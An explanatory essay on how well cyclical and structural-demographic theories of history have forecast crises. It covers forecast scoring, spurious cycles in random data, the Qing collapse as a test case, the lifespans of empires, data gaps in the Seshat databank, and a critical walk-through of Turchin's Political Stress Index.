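# The forecasting record of cyclical and structural-demographic theories of history

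## What cycle theories of history claim, and how to score their forecasts

Cycle theories of history hold that a society or an economy passes repeatedly through the same sequence of phases, at fixed or variable intervals. In the fourteenth century, the North African historian Ibn Khaldun described such a cycle in the dynasties of the Maghreb. Bedouins with strong group solidarity (he called it *asabiya*) came out of the desert and took the coastal cities. Within about four generations their dynasty lost that solidarity and grew corrupt, and a new group of Bedouins replaced it. Later authors have found cycles in debt, prices, population, generations and war, and several of them have used their cycles to forecast crises. One of these later authors is Peter Turchin, a former population biologist who now models political instability. Scheidel (2026), in *Toward a new universal history?*, notes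 the prominent role of Ibn Khaldun's book in Turchin's thinking.

### Counting years or measuring pressures

Some cycle theories have a fixed period, so a forecaster can date the next turning point (when a trend reverses or a new phase begins) by adding the length of the cycle to the date of the last one. The forecaster need not consider the present state of the economy or the government. In *The Fourth Turning*, William Strauss and Neil Howe place a crisis at the end of every *saeculum*, a span of roughly 85 years, or one long human life. Shook (2025) extends their scheme in *Philosophical Historiography, Military History, and 2020s Crisis War* and finds a regular period of major war across fourteen centuries of English and American history.

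A feedback theory makes forecasts from the current state of the system rather than by counting years. Turchin, in *Does History Cycle?*, explains the difference with mice and weasels. When mice are plentiful, weasels multiply. The weasels then eat most of the mice and starve, and the surviving mice start to breed again. To predict when the mouse population will crash, one has to count the weasels, and knowing how long ago it last crashed is not much help.

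For human societies, Turchin's nearest equivalent of the weasels is elite overproduction, which occurs when more people hold or seek elite positions than the society has positions for. The speed of the cycle depends on how fast elites multiply. He puts the cycle at a century or less where elite men had many wives, and at two to three centuries in Christian societies. In Mamluk Egypt (1250–1517), the rulers bought their military elite on the slave markets and barred these men's sons from joining it, so elite numbers depended on purchases. The regime survived even the Black Death and fell only when the Ottomans conquered it.

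Turchin dismisses rigidly fixed cycles as pseudoscience. In *Cliodynamics is Not “Cyclical History”* (2020), he adds that cyclical historians seldom specify a mechanism and do not test their cycles on independently gathered data. Both complaints seem fair, but a fixed period has the advantage of predicting a date that can turn out to be wrong. Turchin allows that many things can hasten or delay a crisis. Unless a feedback theorist has specified beforehand which variables count and what levels of them signal trouble, readers can't distinguish a late crisis from a failed theory.

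The best-known theories with a forecasting record are these, and some of them mix the two approaches:

- Structural-demographic theory, which Turchin developed from the work of the sociologist Jack Goldstone, traces instability to falling popular well-being, competition within the elite and a weakening state. It is the main theory in cliodynamics, the research program that builds mathematical models of historical change and tests them on historical data.
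- The long-term debt cycle of the investor Ray Dalio takes about 75 to 80 years, in which debts build up and are then written down, restructured or inflated away. It has a mechanism as well as a length.
- Long waves, or Kondratiev waves after the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratiev, are swings of 45 to 60 years between faster and slower growth.
- The property cycle is a shorter swing, of about 18 years, in land prices and building. The economist Ravi Batra also counted decades when he forecast a depression for 1990.
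- Strauss and Howe's generational theory explains each crisis by the character of the generations alive at the time.
- Theories of great-power war, such as the political scientist George Modelski's, tie the largest wars to the replacement of one leading world power by another, roughly once a century.

### What a forecast has to state

Most long-range forecasts are impossible to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found little. Often the wording was too vague. A 1964 forecast that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases will be available" in 2000 could mean a universal vaccine or merely wide use of the ordinary ones. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked. The true figure was about 370,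 so the forecast was slightly too high.

A scoreable forecast needs a defined event, a date range, a probability, a baseline to beat, and publication before the event. The event must be more specific than "crisis". Turchin framed his prediction for the 2020s in two measures of violence, and he points out that a single attack such as the Oklahoma City bombing can make one of them spike. He would have had two chances to be right if he had waited for the data before choosing between them. The date range needs an end as well as a start, because a forecast with no end date can never fail. A score also means little without a probability. Muehlhauser observes that a forecaster who is right half the time has done well if he claimed 50% confidence and badly if he claimed 90%.

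Forecasts are scored against a baseline because some are easy to get right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock compared his experts with a "dart-throwing chimp", which has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly whether a state's borders will expand, contract or stay the same. This baseline is easy to beat because borders seldom move, so someone who knew nothing about the country could do it by always answering "the same". A harder baseline is the base rate, which is how often the event happens anyway.

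Cycle theorists often publish their forecasts before the events they predict. Strauss and Howe published their forecast of a 2020s crisis about thirty years in advance. Shook expects events to confirm or disprove it soon, but whether they can disprove it depends on what he would accept as the absence of a crisis.

Because a forecast can take thirty years to test, theorists also use retrodiction, which means testing a theory on past events that its author did not use to build it. Orlandi and Turchin (2025), in *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of Japan*, credit structural-demographic studies with predicting or "retrodicting" instability in about 20 past societies. The weakness of any retrodiction is that its author usually knows when the revolution came, which can bias even an honest author's choice of wage series or starting year. In a strong retrodiction, the author fixes the model and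 the measures first, someone else gathers the data, and the sample includes quiet periods as well as collapses so that false alarms can be counted.

The usual measure for forecasts with probabilities is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives an example of ten rain forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.095, while someone with no skill who gave the base rate of 30% each time would have scored 0.21. (The paper reports these as 0.19 and 0.42 because it adds up the errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles the scale.) The forecaster's score was therefore about 55% lower than the base-rate score, and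 this proportional reduction is the Brier skill score.

The skill score is the better measure, because a raw Brier score depends on how common the event is. If crises come in one year out of 15, a forecaster who says "0%" every year scores 0.067, which looks excellent but shows no skill. For this reason, NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, warns in training slides against comparing Brier scores across different samples.

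### How often a vague forecast comes true

Suppose that crises arrive at random, once every 15 years on average. The probability that a window of *t* years contains at least one is then 1 − exp(−*t*/15), which is about 6% for one year, 49% for ten years and 74% for twenty. A forecaster who predicts a crisis "in the next two decades" will therefore be right about three times in four, even with no information about when crises will occur.

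A loose definition of the event has the same effect as a wide window. Suppose, for illustration, that civil unrest, a financial crash or a war would each count, and that each occurs independently once every 15 years on average. One of the three then occurs every five years on average, and a ten-year window has an 86% chance of containing at least one. The real base rate depends on the country and on how severe an event must be to count, and settling it is often the hardest part of scoring a forecast.

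One success is very weak evidence of skill at these odds. If a forecaster puts 80% on a crisis within ten years and the crisis comes, the Brier score is 0.04, against 0.26 for someone who quoted the base rate of 49%. If no crisis comes, the scores are 0.64 and 0.24. Over many such windows, always saying 80% gives an average score of 0.35, clearly worse than the 0.25 from quoting the base rate. Even a run of successes may be luck. Three ten-year windows in a row will all contain a crisis about 12% of the time, and three twenty-year windows about 40%.

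### Cycles in data that have none

Both historical and random series rise and fall, and the random ones can look remarkably orderly. The statistician Eugen Slutsky showed this in 1927 in a paper whose English version is *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes* (1937). He did the work at a Moscow research institute headed by Kondratiev (Mahon and Davies, 2009, *The Meaning of Slutsky*).

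Slutsky took the last digits of the numbers drawn in a government lottery and summed them in overlapping groups of ten, first the first to the tenth, then the second to the eleventh, and so on. Neighboring sums share nine of their ten digits, so their correlation is 0.9 even though the digits are independent. A chance run of high digits raises the sums for a while and then drops out of them. On a graph the sums form waves, and one stretch closely follows an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877. When he summed the sums in the same way, the lengths of the resulting half-waves varied about as much, relative to their average, as the lengths of 93 real business cycles in 12 countries (48.6% against 47.0%).

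Real series often work like this. Slutsky's example was a harvest, which depends on many days of rain. A stock of debt or the level of wages also depends on past events.

After removing the slower swings from a section of the doubly summed series, he found six successive waves of nearly equal length. After a number of waves, each such pattern broke up and another with a different wavelength took its place. With a series as short as most economic statistics, he wrote, "we should be tempted to consider the sequence as strictly periodic".

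Barnett (2006), in *Chancing an interpretation*, separates a "statistical" from a "real" interpretation of this result. On the statistical interpretation, the waves are only a product of the adding-up. On the real one, actual economies add up random shocks, so the booms and slumps are genuine but nothing sets their timing. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell had earlier compared this to a rocking horse, which swings fairly regularly even when hit with a club at irregular moments. On either interpretation, the gap between the last two crises is a poor guide to the date of the next. This undermines theories that only count years, but a feedback theory can still work if its author can measure the current position in the cycle.

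Analysts can also create cycles in data by the way they clean them. *Detrending and financial cycle facts across G7 countries* (Schüler, 2018) examines a smoothing filter that international banking rules recommend for spotting credit booms. The filter amplifies the variance of swings of around 20 to 30 years by a factor of up to 204 and hides shorter ones. As a result, countries with quite different histories seem to have cycles of similar length. With a simpler method that lacks this fault, credit cycles still averaged around 15 years, compared with 6 for GDP.

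A few apparent repetitions may not establish a cycle, because random variation can produce them too. Astronomers have this problem with quasars, whose brightness varies at random. Vaughan, Uttley and colleagues (2016), in *False periodicities in quasar time-domain surveys*, re-examined a quasar that seemed to brighten and dim about every five years, based on about ten years of data. They simulated 100,000 light curves from each of two random processes with no period. One or two in every thousand looked convincingly periodic, and most of these showed fewer than three cycles. In a preliminary test with hundreds of precise brightness readings, even a perfectly regular signal was hard to tell from noise with fewer than two cycles, and fairly easy with about five. An 80-year cycle has had time for about three repetitions since American independence, and historians disagree about the dates of its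 turning points.

If four crises happen at random times, the probability that all three gaps between them lie within 25% of their average is about 4%, or 1 in 24. Such regularity is weak evidence for a cycle when an author is free to choose the country, the starting date and the kind of event. The author can easily go through 24 lists of crises, and should then expect to find one that looks regular by chance. Vaughan and colleagues call this the "look elsewhere" effect.

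At least one believer in long waves has conceded part of this. In *A Hard-Science Approach to Kondratieff's Economic Cycle*, Modis (2024) compared 25,000 random series with the sunspot record and found one in which six of the eight peaks lined up rather well. He grants that random numbers would match a series of only two or three periods even more easily, and some of his own charts contain no more than that.

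### Flattering the record

A forecast can also seem more accurate than it was if the forecaster changes its terms afterwards. The forecaster may choose the event later, counting whichever bad thing happened as the predicted "crisis". Turchin calls the historical version of this "Procrustean": the theorist stretches the record in some places and trims it in others until it fits the cycle. The forecaster may also move the date. Someone who extends a ten-year window by another ten years after nothing happens has in effect made a twenty-year forecast, and has raised the chance of success by luck from 49% to 74%. Honest scoring counts the first window as a miss and the extension as a new forecast.

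People also tend to remember the forecasts that came true. If twenty people each name a different year within the same two decades, each has about a 6% chance of being right, but the chance that at least one of them is right is again 74%. That person will get the publicity. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, who study management, argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event may even be a sign of poor judgment. They studied three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the *Wall Street Journal*. Warwick Business School's summary, *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, reports that the experts who had scored a big success against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the long term. People who often make extreme predictions will get some extreme events right, but will be badly wrong in the ordinary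 years between them. Judging a cycle theorist therefore requires all of their dated forecasts, including the ones nobody quotes any more.

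## Secular cycles in agrarian states and the historical evidence for them

A secular cycle is a rise and fall in population, elite numbers and state strength over about two to three centuries. The idea grew out of Jack Goldstone's attempt in the late 1970s to explain why revolutions come in clusters. Rebellions broke out across Europe, the Ottoman Empire and China in the mid-seventeenth century, and a second wave came in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth. Goldstone (2017), in *Demographic Structural Theory*, recalls that he had no explanation until he worked as a teaching assistant for a course on the American baby boom. That generation had strained housing, universities, the labor market and the federal budget at once. He reasoned that a longer population surge in a more rigid, pre-industrial economy could turn the poor, the elite and the state against one another at the same time.

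Goldstone spent several weeks in the library collecting population figures. He found that population had grown substantially for half a century before every major revolution or rebellion between 1500 and 1900. His dissertation committee rejected the proposal anyway. Theda Skocpol, a leading scholar of revolutions, objected that people are not passive animals who rebel under population pressure, and she doubted that the data were good enough. Goldstone eventually published the theory, which explained how states break down, in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991). In *Secular Cycles* (2009), Turchin and the historian Sergey Nefedov extended it to the full cycle by adding how states recover, with cases from England, France, Russia and Rome.

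### How the cycle runs

The cycle starts with peace and growth under a newly consolidated state. Population then outgrows the supply of good land. Farmers plow poorer soil, so each additional worker adds less food. Families compete for plots, which lets landlords raise rents, and people without land look for work in the towns, which pushes wages down.

High rents and cheap labor make landowners rich, and later generations often remember these decades as a golden age. More families can afford to educate a son for office or to live as gentry, but the number of offices hardly changes. The result is elite overproduction. Disappointed candidates form factions, and some offer to lead the discontented poor.

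Meanwhile the government needs a larger army and more officials as the population grows. The poor have little left to tax and the elite resist paying. As its finances fail, the state can no longer afford to relieve a famine or put down a revolt. A trigger such as a lost war, a bad harvest or an assassination can then bring it down.

War, famine and disease reduce the population, so land per person and wages recover. Turchin and Korotayev (2020) argue in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* that disorder continues until elite overproduction reverses as well. The surplus nobles still want incomes and posts, and they now have fewer peasants to live off. They go on fighting until enough of them have died, dropped into the common population or found a place in a reorganized state. Turchin and Korotayev contrast this with what they call the "crude" Malthusian explanation,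 in which poverty alone causes disorder and peace should return once wages recover. They argue that the crude version accounts for neither the start nor the end of Russia's Time of Troubles in the early seventeenth century.

The length of the crisis therefore varies. Reform, revolution, depopulation or foreign conquest can each relieve the pressure, and the theory does not specify which will.

### The collapse of the Qing dynasty

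China's last dynasty, the Qing, left unusually good records. *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China* (Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the population grew from 125 million in 1700 to more than 400 million in 1850. Farmland barely increased, and by the paper's figures the area per person fell from 4.98 *mu* in 1766 to 2.89 in 1812 (about 0.31 to 0.18 hectares). Prison records from Australia suggest that unskilled Chinese laborers also became shorter, from 164 cm in 1810–50 to under 162 cm by the end of the century.

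Men reached high office mainly through a series of examinations. At the metropolitan examination, one of the last in the series, 154 of 2,500 candidates passed in 1691 (6.2%) and 209 of 6,000 passed in 1850 (3.5%). At the provincial examination in Beijing, the pass rate fell from 4.6% in 1654 to 1.8% in 1874. The government made the competition for office worse by selling more than 315,000 degrees between 1820 and 1850 to raise money. The share of officials who had bought their degrees rose from 22% in 1764 to 51% in 1871.

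Hong Xiuquan failed the examinations four times and then led the Taiping Rebellion (1850–64), in which more than 20 million people died. Most of his senior commanders had also failed, several repeatedly. Farmers, miners and charcoal burners filled the ranks. Few cases more closely match the theory's picture of frustrated elites leading an impoverished population.

State finances were the last to deteriorate. Revenue exceeded spending until 1840, despite a series of expensive campaigns. The government then spent over 290 million taels of silver suppressing the Taiping and later had to pay war indemnities, while traditional policy kept taxes light.

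To test the theory, Orlandi and colleagues measured popular distress by the scarcity of farmland, elite competition by the scarcity of the highest degrees relative to population, and fiscal distress by the deficit as a share of revenue. They multiplied the three measures to get a Political Stress Index (PSI) for each of 28 decades and compared it with the number of years of internal war in that decade. The index accounted for about half of the variation in internal war. It also rose before the fighting did, and its value in one decade helped to predict internal war in the next, even after they allowed for wars already under way. Droughts, famines and foreign wars showed no significant relationship to internal war, and the dynasty had survived many of each in its first century and a half.

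This is a better test than a narrative of the collapse alone, because it includes the peaceful eighteenth century, but it has several weaknesses. Farmland was almost constant, so land scarcity is close to a measure of population. The scarcity of degrees also depends heavily on population, so two of the three components largely repeat the same information. The third partly measures the outcome, since rebellions cost money to suppress. Orlandi and colleagues filled gaps in the data with smooth curves based on later figures as well as earlier ones, so the index for a given decade may include information from later decades. Smooth series that rise over two centuries also correlate with one another easily, and 28 decades of them contain far fewer than 28 independent observations. The test of the rival explanation, foreign pressure, was weak because it counted a year of defeat by Britain the same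 as a year of successful conquest in Central Asia.

The dates of some figures are also uncertain. In the article's text, land per person falls from 7.87 *mu* in 1736 to 2.78 in 1851, but its table gives the same two figures for 1600 and 1887. The discrepancy makes little difference to the long decline, but it matters a good deal for a claim that the index leads unrest by ten years.

The index peaked in the 1840s, just before the Taiping Rebellion, so a forecaster using it at the time would have had an impressive warning. But the White Lotus uprising had begun in 1794, when the budget was still in surplus, and the dynasty lasted until the revolution of 1911. By then the pressures had partly eased, because the wars had cut the population and the pass rate at the metropolitan examination was back to 5.5% in 1890. Orlandi and colleagues attribute the final collapse to the rise of independent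 military leaders and to foreign powers. Their explanation is plausible, but much of it lies outside the three pressures in the index.

### Retrodictions and the missing quiet cases

Turchin and Korotayev list 21 entries in their table of structural-demographic case studies, most of them single crises and two of them surveys of many. Six come from Goldstone's 1991 book and seven from *Secular Cycles*. They concede that Goldstone's first tests had "an element of circularity", because he used the same data to build the theory. The later studies, they argue, are valid retrodictions because they brought in new data. New data do remove that particular fault, but not the bias that comes from knowing when each crisis happened, and the researchers chose the measures of distress separately for each country. For the Qing they used land rather than wages, for the sensible reason that most people farmed.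 (They report that wages give similar results.)

A larger problem is that nearly every entry in the table is a crisis, so nobody can count the false alarms. Suppose 20 crises all followed periods of high pressure, but so did 80 quiet periods. A forecaster who warned of a crisis whenever pressure was high would then be right one time in five.

Goldstone also looked at quiet periods. He writes that Europe, the Ottoman Empire and China had no revolutions or major rebellions from roughly 1450 to 1550 and from 1660 to 1760, and that their populations hardly grew in those years. This is probably the best comparison in the early literature, but it contains fewer independent cases than it seems to. Disease and bad weather held back population in many countries at the same time, so in effect he had two worldwide surges in population and two worldwide pauses.

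The first pause is also a problem for the theory because it includes the German Peasants' War of 1524–25 and the Wars of the Roses in England, which appear in Turchin and Korotayev's table as a successful case. Turchin and Nefedov can explain the Wars of the Roses as a fight among nobles who had become too numerous for a population that the Black Death had reduced. A crisis can therefore support the theory whether it follows population growth or, if elite numbers were still high, population decline. This is consistent, but it makes the number of elites decisive, and historians can seldom count them well. Even for the Qing, Orlandi and colleagues had no reliable estimate of the elite population and used degrees per head instead.

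In *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) widened the sample to 168 crises, from prehistory to the industrial age, and recorded what followed each, such as civil war, epidemics or constitutional reform. They found that these consequences were largely unpredictable and did not correlate with one another, and concluded that there is no "typical" crisis. Structural-demographic theory can therefore be used to forecast a high risk of serious trouble, but it provides little basis for predicting what kind of trouble or how bad it will be.

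*Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, describes four states that escaped the worst outcomes: early Republican Rome, England in the first half of the nineteenth century, Russia under Alexander II, and the United States in the Progressive Era around 1900. In each, rulers responded to growing unrest with reforms, sometimes combined with repression or the use of colonies. These cases show that high pressure need not end in collapse. The researchers call such escapes rare, but they cannot establish this from four societies that already showed signs of crisis. They would also need to know how many others had high pressure and little unrest. Whether Russia counts as an escape depends on the end date, because the reforms of the 1860s helped it avoid a civil war on the scale of the Taiping Rebellion, but the dynasty fell in 1917.

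In an independent survey of the field, *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026) examined 127 works and similarly found that researchers apply structural-demographic theory more often than they test it. Turchin wrote or co-wrote about a third of the works.

### Whether states grow fragile with age

If states usually broke down after two or three centuries, their lifespans should cluster in that range. Researchers can check this without measuring wages or elites, using only the start and end dates of a set of states that includes both short-lived and long-lived ones.

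The key quantity is the hazard rate, the risk that a state ends in the coming year, given that it has lasted until now. The hazard rises steeply with age for human adults but is constant for a radioactive atom, so knowing an atom's age doesn't help predict when it will decay. If a state has a constant hazard of λ per year, its probability of surviving *t* years is exp(−λ*t*). If it is already *s* years old, its probability of surviving another *t* years is exp(−λ(*s* + *t*)) / exp(−λ*s*) = exp(−λ*t*), which doesn't depend on *s*.

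Haywood reports in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with half over within ten years. An emperor who had reigned for thirty years was as likely to last another ten as one who had just taken the throne.

Samuel Arbesman found the same pattern for states in 2011, in a sample of 41 empires from before 600 CE. Their lifespans fitted a constant hazard with an average of about 220 years. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the past five thousand years. Under a constant hazard, the standard deviation of the lifespans equals their mean, and the median is 69% of it. The lifespans in his sample came very close to this, with a mean of 298 years, a standard deviation of 310 and a median of 210. At that rate, an empire has a 15% chance of ending in the next fifty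 years, whether it is 20 or 400 years old. He found no significant departure from the pattern in a formal test, although the test was somewhat lenient because he took the average lifespan from the same data.

A larger study, *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023) by Marten Scheffer, Egbert van Nes and colleagues, found instead that a state's risk of ending rises over its first 200 years and then levels off. The study covered 324 premodern states, according to Washington State University's summary, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. An article on the website Resilience reports that the rise appeared in both of the databases the researchers used. The university's summary mentions environmental damage and growing inequality as possible causes. Tim Kohler, one of the researchers, thinks droughts and other catastrophes are often only triggers, and that their effect depends on the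 society's internal condition.

The two results may differ partly because of which states each list includes. Ciliberti's list includes modern empires that lasted only a few years, such as the Third Reich, and these raise the apparent risk to young states. But an ancient kingdom that collapsed within a decade may have left no record. If many such kingdoms are missing, young states will seem safer than they were, and the risk of collapse will seem to rise with age even if it was constant.

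If a state's risk of ending rises over its first two centuries, that would fit the secular-cycle theory, in which pressures need time to build up, but it would fit several other theories equally well. The end of a state is also a different event from a structural-demographic crisis, since the Qing outlived the Taiping Rebellion by almost fifty years and England survived its civil war. The disagreement makes only a limited difference to forecasting. If Ciliberti is right, a state's age is useless to a forecaster. Even if Scheffer and colleagues are right, a forecaster can say that a state of 200 years is more fragile than one of 50, but can't use age to predict when it will end, and age beyond 200 years adds no information.

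*A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2026) fits a single curve of growth, peak and decline to the territory of maritime, land-based and wartime empires. A curve fitted to a complete record does not show that anyone could have recognized the peak at the time. Ciliberti found that empires lasting less than three centuries typically grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they ended, with no decline as a warning. Only longer-lived empires shrank first, over roughly the last fifth of their existence.

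### Gaps in the historical record

Many of the newer studies depend on Seshat, a databank that Turchin helped to found. It covers about 600 societies with more than 36,000 data points, according to the Complexity Science Hub, a Vienna research institute where members of the team work. About 30% of the works that Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos reviewed engage with Seshat, so a mistake in how it handles missing information can affect many results.

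The handling of missing data has already changed the result of one Seshat study, on religion. In 2019 several of the researchers who built Seshat reported in *Nature* that complex societies arose before belief in moralizing gods, who punish wrongdoing. Bret Beheim and colleagues then showed that most of the relevant data points were missing and that the original team had recoded them as evidence that such gods were absent. When Beheim's group used only the observed data, or filled the gaps by standard statistical methods, the result reversed. The original team retracted the article in 2021.

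Records of unrest can mislead in the same way as the data in the retracted study, although that study did not test secular cycles. A century without recorded revolts may have been peaceful, or its chronicles may be lost. If a researcher enters zero in both cases, early and poorly documented periods will look calm, and a state will seem to grow less stable only because its later records are better.

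Buried coins provide evidence of instability that doesn't depend on chronicles. People have always hidden their savings and dug them up again in peaceful times, but in a civil war many owners die or flee, and the coins stay in the ground. In *Coin hoards speak of population declines in Ancient Rome* (2009), Turchin and Walter Scheidel used hoards to address a dispute among historians over whether the Roman citizen population of Italy had shrunk or more than doubled in the first century BCE. They fitted a model of hoards and population to the years before 100 BCE, and the model then predicted a decline. Turchin returned to hoards as a numerical measure of instability in April 2026, according to the archive page *Work on Structural-Demographic Theory*.

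Hoards are valuable for retrodiction because the people who find and catalog them usually have no interest in the theory. But they are ambiguous evidence, since an invasion leaves coins in the ground just as a civil war does. *Why Did They Not Recover the Hoards?* adds that some Romans may never have intended to retrieve what they buried, and the Frome hoard in England is a possible example. Modern construction and metal-detecting laws also affect which hoards come to light. *Systematic bias in humanities datasets* (Mordechai, Stahl and colleagues, 2025) examines the bias in one large collection of ancient and medieval coin finds.

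The Seshat team has also tried gathering data with language models, since doing so by hand takes years. *Persuasively Wrong* (Zsambok, 2026) mentions that collaborators in Hong Kong hired more than 100 assistants for a single archaeological database. The team asked the models about assassinations, civil wars, rural uprisings and similar events in 571 states and societies, from the thirty-first century BCE to the present (Holder, 2026, *Unravelling Hallucinations*). The aim, according to *The Feverish Library* (Reddish, 2026), was to locate the crisis phases of past states systematically.

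Such a list could supply what the earlier case studies lack, because it would cover each society's quiet centuries as well as its famous crises. But the titles of the three accounts indicate that people had to go back and check the models' answers. Random errors would only blur any real pattern. The more serious danger is that a model trained on existing histories will find more revolts in periods that historians already describe as decline, because they have written most about those periods. The dataset would then show a cycle that may never have happened. To rule this out, the checkers would have to examine the calm periods as carefully as the crises, preferably without knowing which phase the theory assigns to each.

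## How the Political Stress Index is calculated

Goldstone devised the Political Stress Index for his study of the English Revolution. *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability* (Turchin, 2013) changed the formulas and applied them to the United States. *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability in the United Kingdom after 1960* (Ortmans, Mazzeo and Meshcherina, 2017) applied Turchin's version to Britain.

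### The three components

PSI = MMP × EMP × SFD

Mass mobilization potential (MMP) stands for the readiness of ordinary people to join a protest or revolt:

MMP = (1/*w*) × *u* × *y*

Here *w* is the relative wage, *u* is the share of the population living in cities, where crowds gather easily, and *y* is the share aged 20 to 29, the age group most open to radical movements. The relative wage falls whenever pay grows more slowly than the economy, even if workers are not getting poorer. Turchin preferred it to the labor share of income because that share includes the salaries of chief executives and corporate lawyers.

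Elite mobilization potential (EMP) covers competition for both money and office:

EMP = (1/*ε*) × (*e*/*s*)

The symbol *ε* is average elite income divided by GDP per person, *e* is the elite's share of the population, and *s* is the number of government posts per person. The ratio *e*/*s* is therefore the number of elite members per post.

State fiscal distress (SFD) is government debt relative to GDP (*d*) times the share of people who distrust the government:

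SFD = *d* × (1 − *T*)

Turchin and Korotayev list the American data. The index starts in 1958 because regular surveys of trust in government began then.

| Symbol | Meaning | Source for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | Typical wage ÷ GDP per person | Production workers' pay and GDP, from the website MeasuringWorth |
| *u* | Share living in cities | *Historical Statistics of the United States* |
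| *y* | Share aged 20 to 29 | Census Bureau |
| *e* | Elite share of the population | No data: computed from *w* |
| *ε* | Average elite income ÷ GDP per person | No data: computed from *w* and *e* |
| *s* | Government posts per person | Federal employment in the nineteenth-century model; a constant in the modern one |
| *d* | Government debt ÷ GDP | Treasury |
| *T* | Share who trust the government | Pew Research Center surveys |

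### Computing the elite from wages

Turchin estimated the size of the elite indirectly, from wages. His reasoning is that when pay lags behind growth, employers keep more of what the economy produces, and more commoners have a chance to get rich and move up. If the elite and the rest of the population have the same balance of births and deaths, the elite's share changes only through this mobility:

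d*e*/d*t* = *μ*₀(*w*₀ − *w*)/*w*

The constant *w*₀ is the relative wage at which as many people leave the elite as enter it, and *μ*₀ sets how fast people move into or out of the elite when the relative wage differs from *w*₀.

Elite income follows from simple division. If a fraction *λ* of the population works, and each worker earns *w* times GDP per person, workers together receive a share *λw* of GDP. The elite divides the rest:

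*ε* = (1 − *λw*)/*e*

Turchin sets *λ* at about 0.5 because children and the old do not work. The formula gives the state no share of GDP. Turchin thought this was reasonable for nineteenth-century America but wrote that the twentieth century needed a more elaborate version. However, Turchin and Korotayev's summary of the modern model has the same formula.

Substituting *ε* into the elite component gives

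EMP = *e*² / [*s*(1 − *λw*)]

Stachowiak and Pasek (2025) point out in *Political Stress Index of Poland* that the index counts elite numbers twice. This is defensible, since a larger elite has both less income and fewer posts per head. But it means doubling the elite quadruples the index, while doubling the debt only doubles it.

### A worked example

Suppose *λ* is 0.5 and the relative wage falls from 1.0 to 0.8. The elite grows from 1% to 2% of the population, debt rises from 50% to 100% of GDP, and distrust rises from 50% to 80%. The urban share, the youth share and the number of posts per person stay the same, so they cancel out.

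| Component | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMP (1/*w*) | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 times |
| EMP (*e*/*ε*) | 0.01/50 = 0.00020 | 0.02/30 = 0.00067 | 3.33 times |
| SFD (*d* × distrust) | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 | 1.00 × 0.80 = 0.80 | 3.20 times |
| PSI | | | 13.3 times |

Average elite income rises as wages fall, then declines as the elite grows. At the start, the elite is 1% of the population and receives half of GDP, so its average member has 50 times GDP per person. If wages fall to 0.8 before the elite has grown, the multiple rises to 60. It falls back to 50 when the elite reaches 1.2% of the population, and to 30 at 2%. In Turchin's model of the northern states before the Civil War, elite income rises from about 1820 and newcomers dilute it after 1840. In his modern model, it resumes rising after 1978 and declines after 1990. Because these figures are averages, the richest can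 keep getting richer while many others in the elite fall behind.

Wages have little direct effect on the index. Their fall to 0.8 raises mass mobilization potential by 25%, but it also makes the existing elite richer, which lowers elite mobilization potential by 17%. The net increase is only 4%. Almost all of the thirteenfold rise comes from debt, distrust and the square of elite numbers. The result depends heavily on the size of the elite, which nobody has measured. The index would have risen 3.3-fold if the elite had stayed at 1%, and 30-fold if it had reached 3%.

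The elite also keeps growing as long as wages stay below *w*₀, even if they have stopped falling. With *w*₀ at 1 and *μ*₀ at 0.002 a year, the values Turchin used for the nineteenth century, a relative wage of 0.8 raises the elite's share of the population by one percentage point every 20 years. After another 20 years at the same wage, the elite would be 3% of the population and the index would have more than doubled again, even if wages, debt and trust had not worsened. The equation has no term that slows entry into the elite when average elite income falls.

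### Comparing the computed elite with data

In Turchin's modern model, the elite's share of the American population roughly triples after 1980. He compared this with the share of households worth more than $1 million in 1995 dollars, which rose from 2.9% to 6.3% between 1983 and 2007, and the share worth more than $5 million, which rose from 0.29% to 1.26%. The first share roughly doubled and the second roughly quadrupled, so the model's increase falls between them. This gives the model some support, but more households pass a fixed cutoff whenever the whole country gets richer, whether or not they compete for elite positions.

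He also cites a 54% increase in candidates for the House of Representatives between 2000 and 2010. Most of that increase came in the 2010 election. There were 1,233 candidates in 2000, 1,377 in 2008 and 1,897 in 2010, and the number fell to 1,711 in 2012.

Stachowiak and Pasek could make a more direct comparison because Poland publishes detailed figures on occupations and pay. They counted managers, senior officials, doctors, lawyers, professors and a tenth of the people in several other professions as the elite. The equation's results matched these counts poorly. Starting from an elite of 10% of the population in 1990, it gave 2% in 2020. When they fitted it to the measured figure for 1998, it gave a negative share by 2020. When they started it in 1950, it put 93% of Poles in the elite around the end of communism.

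The choice of *μ*₀ may be part of the trouble. Turchin used 0.002 for the nineteenth century and 0.1 for the twentieth, with little explanation, and Stachowiak and Pasek took the larger value. At a relative wage of 0.8, that value would add a percentage point to the elite's share of the population in less than five months, which makes very little sense. But Turchin's graph of the modern series sets the prewar average to 1, and the larger value makes sense for an index of elite numbers that starts at 1, which would take 40 years to double at the same rate.

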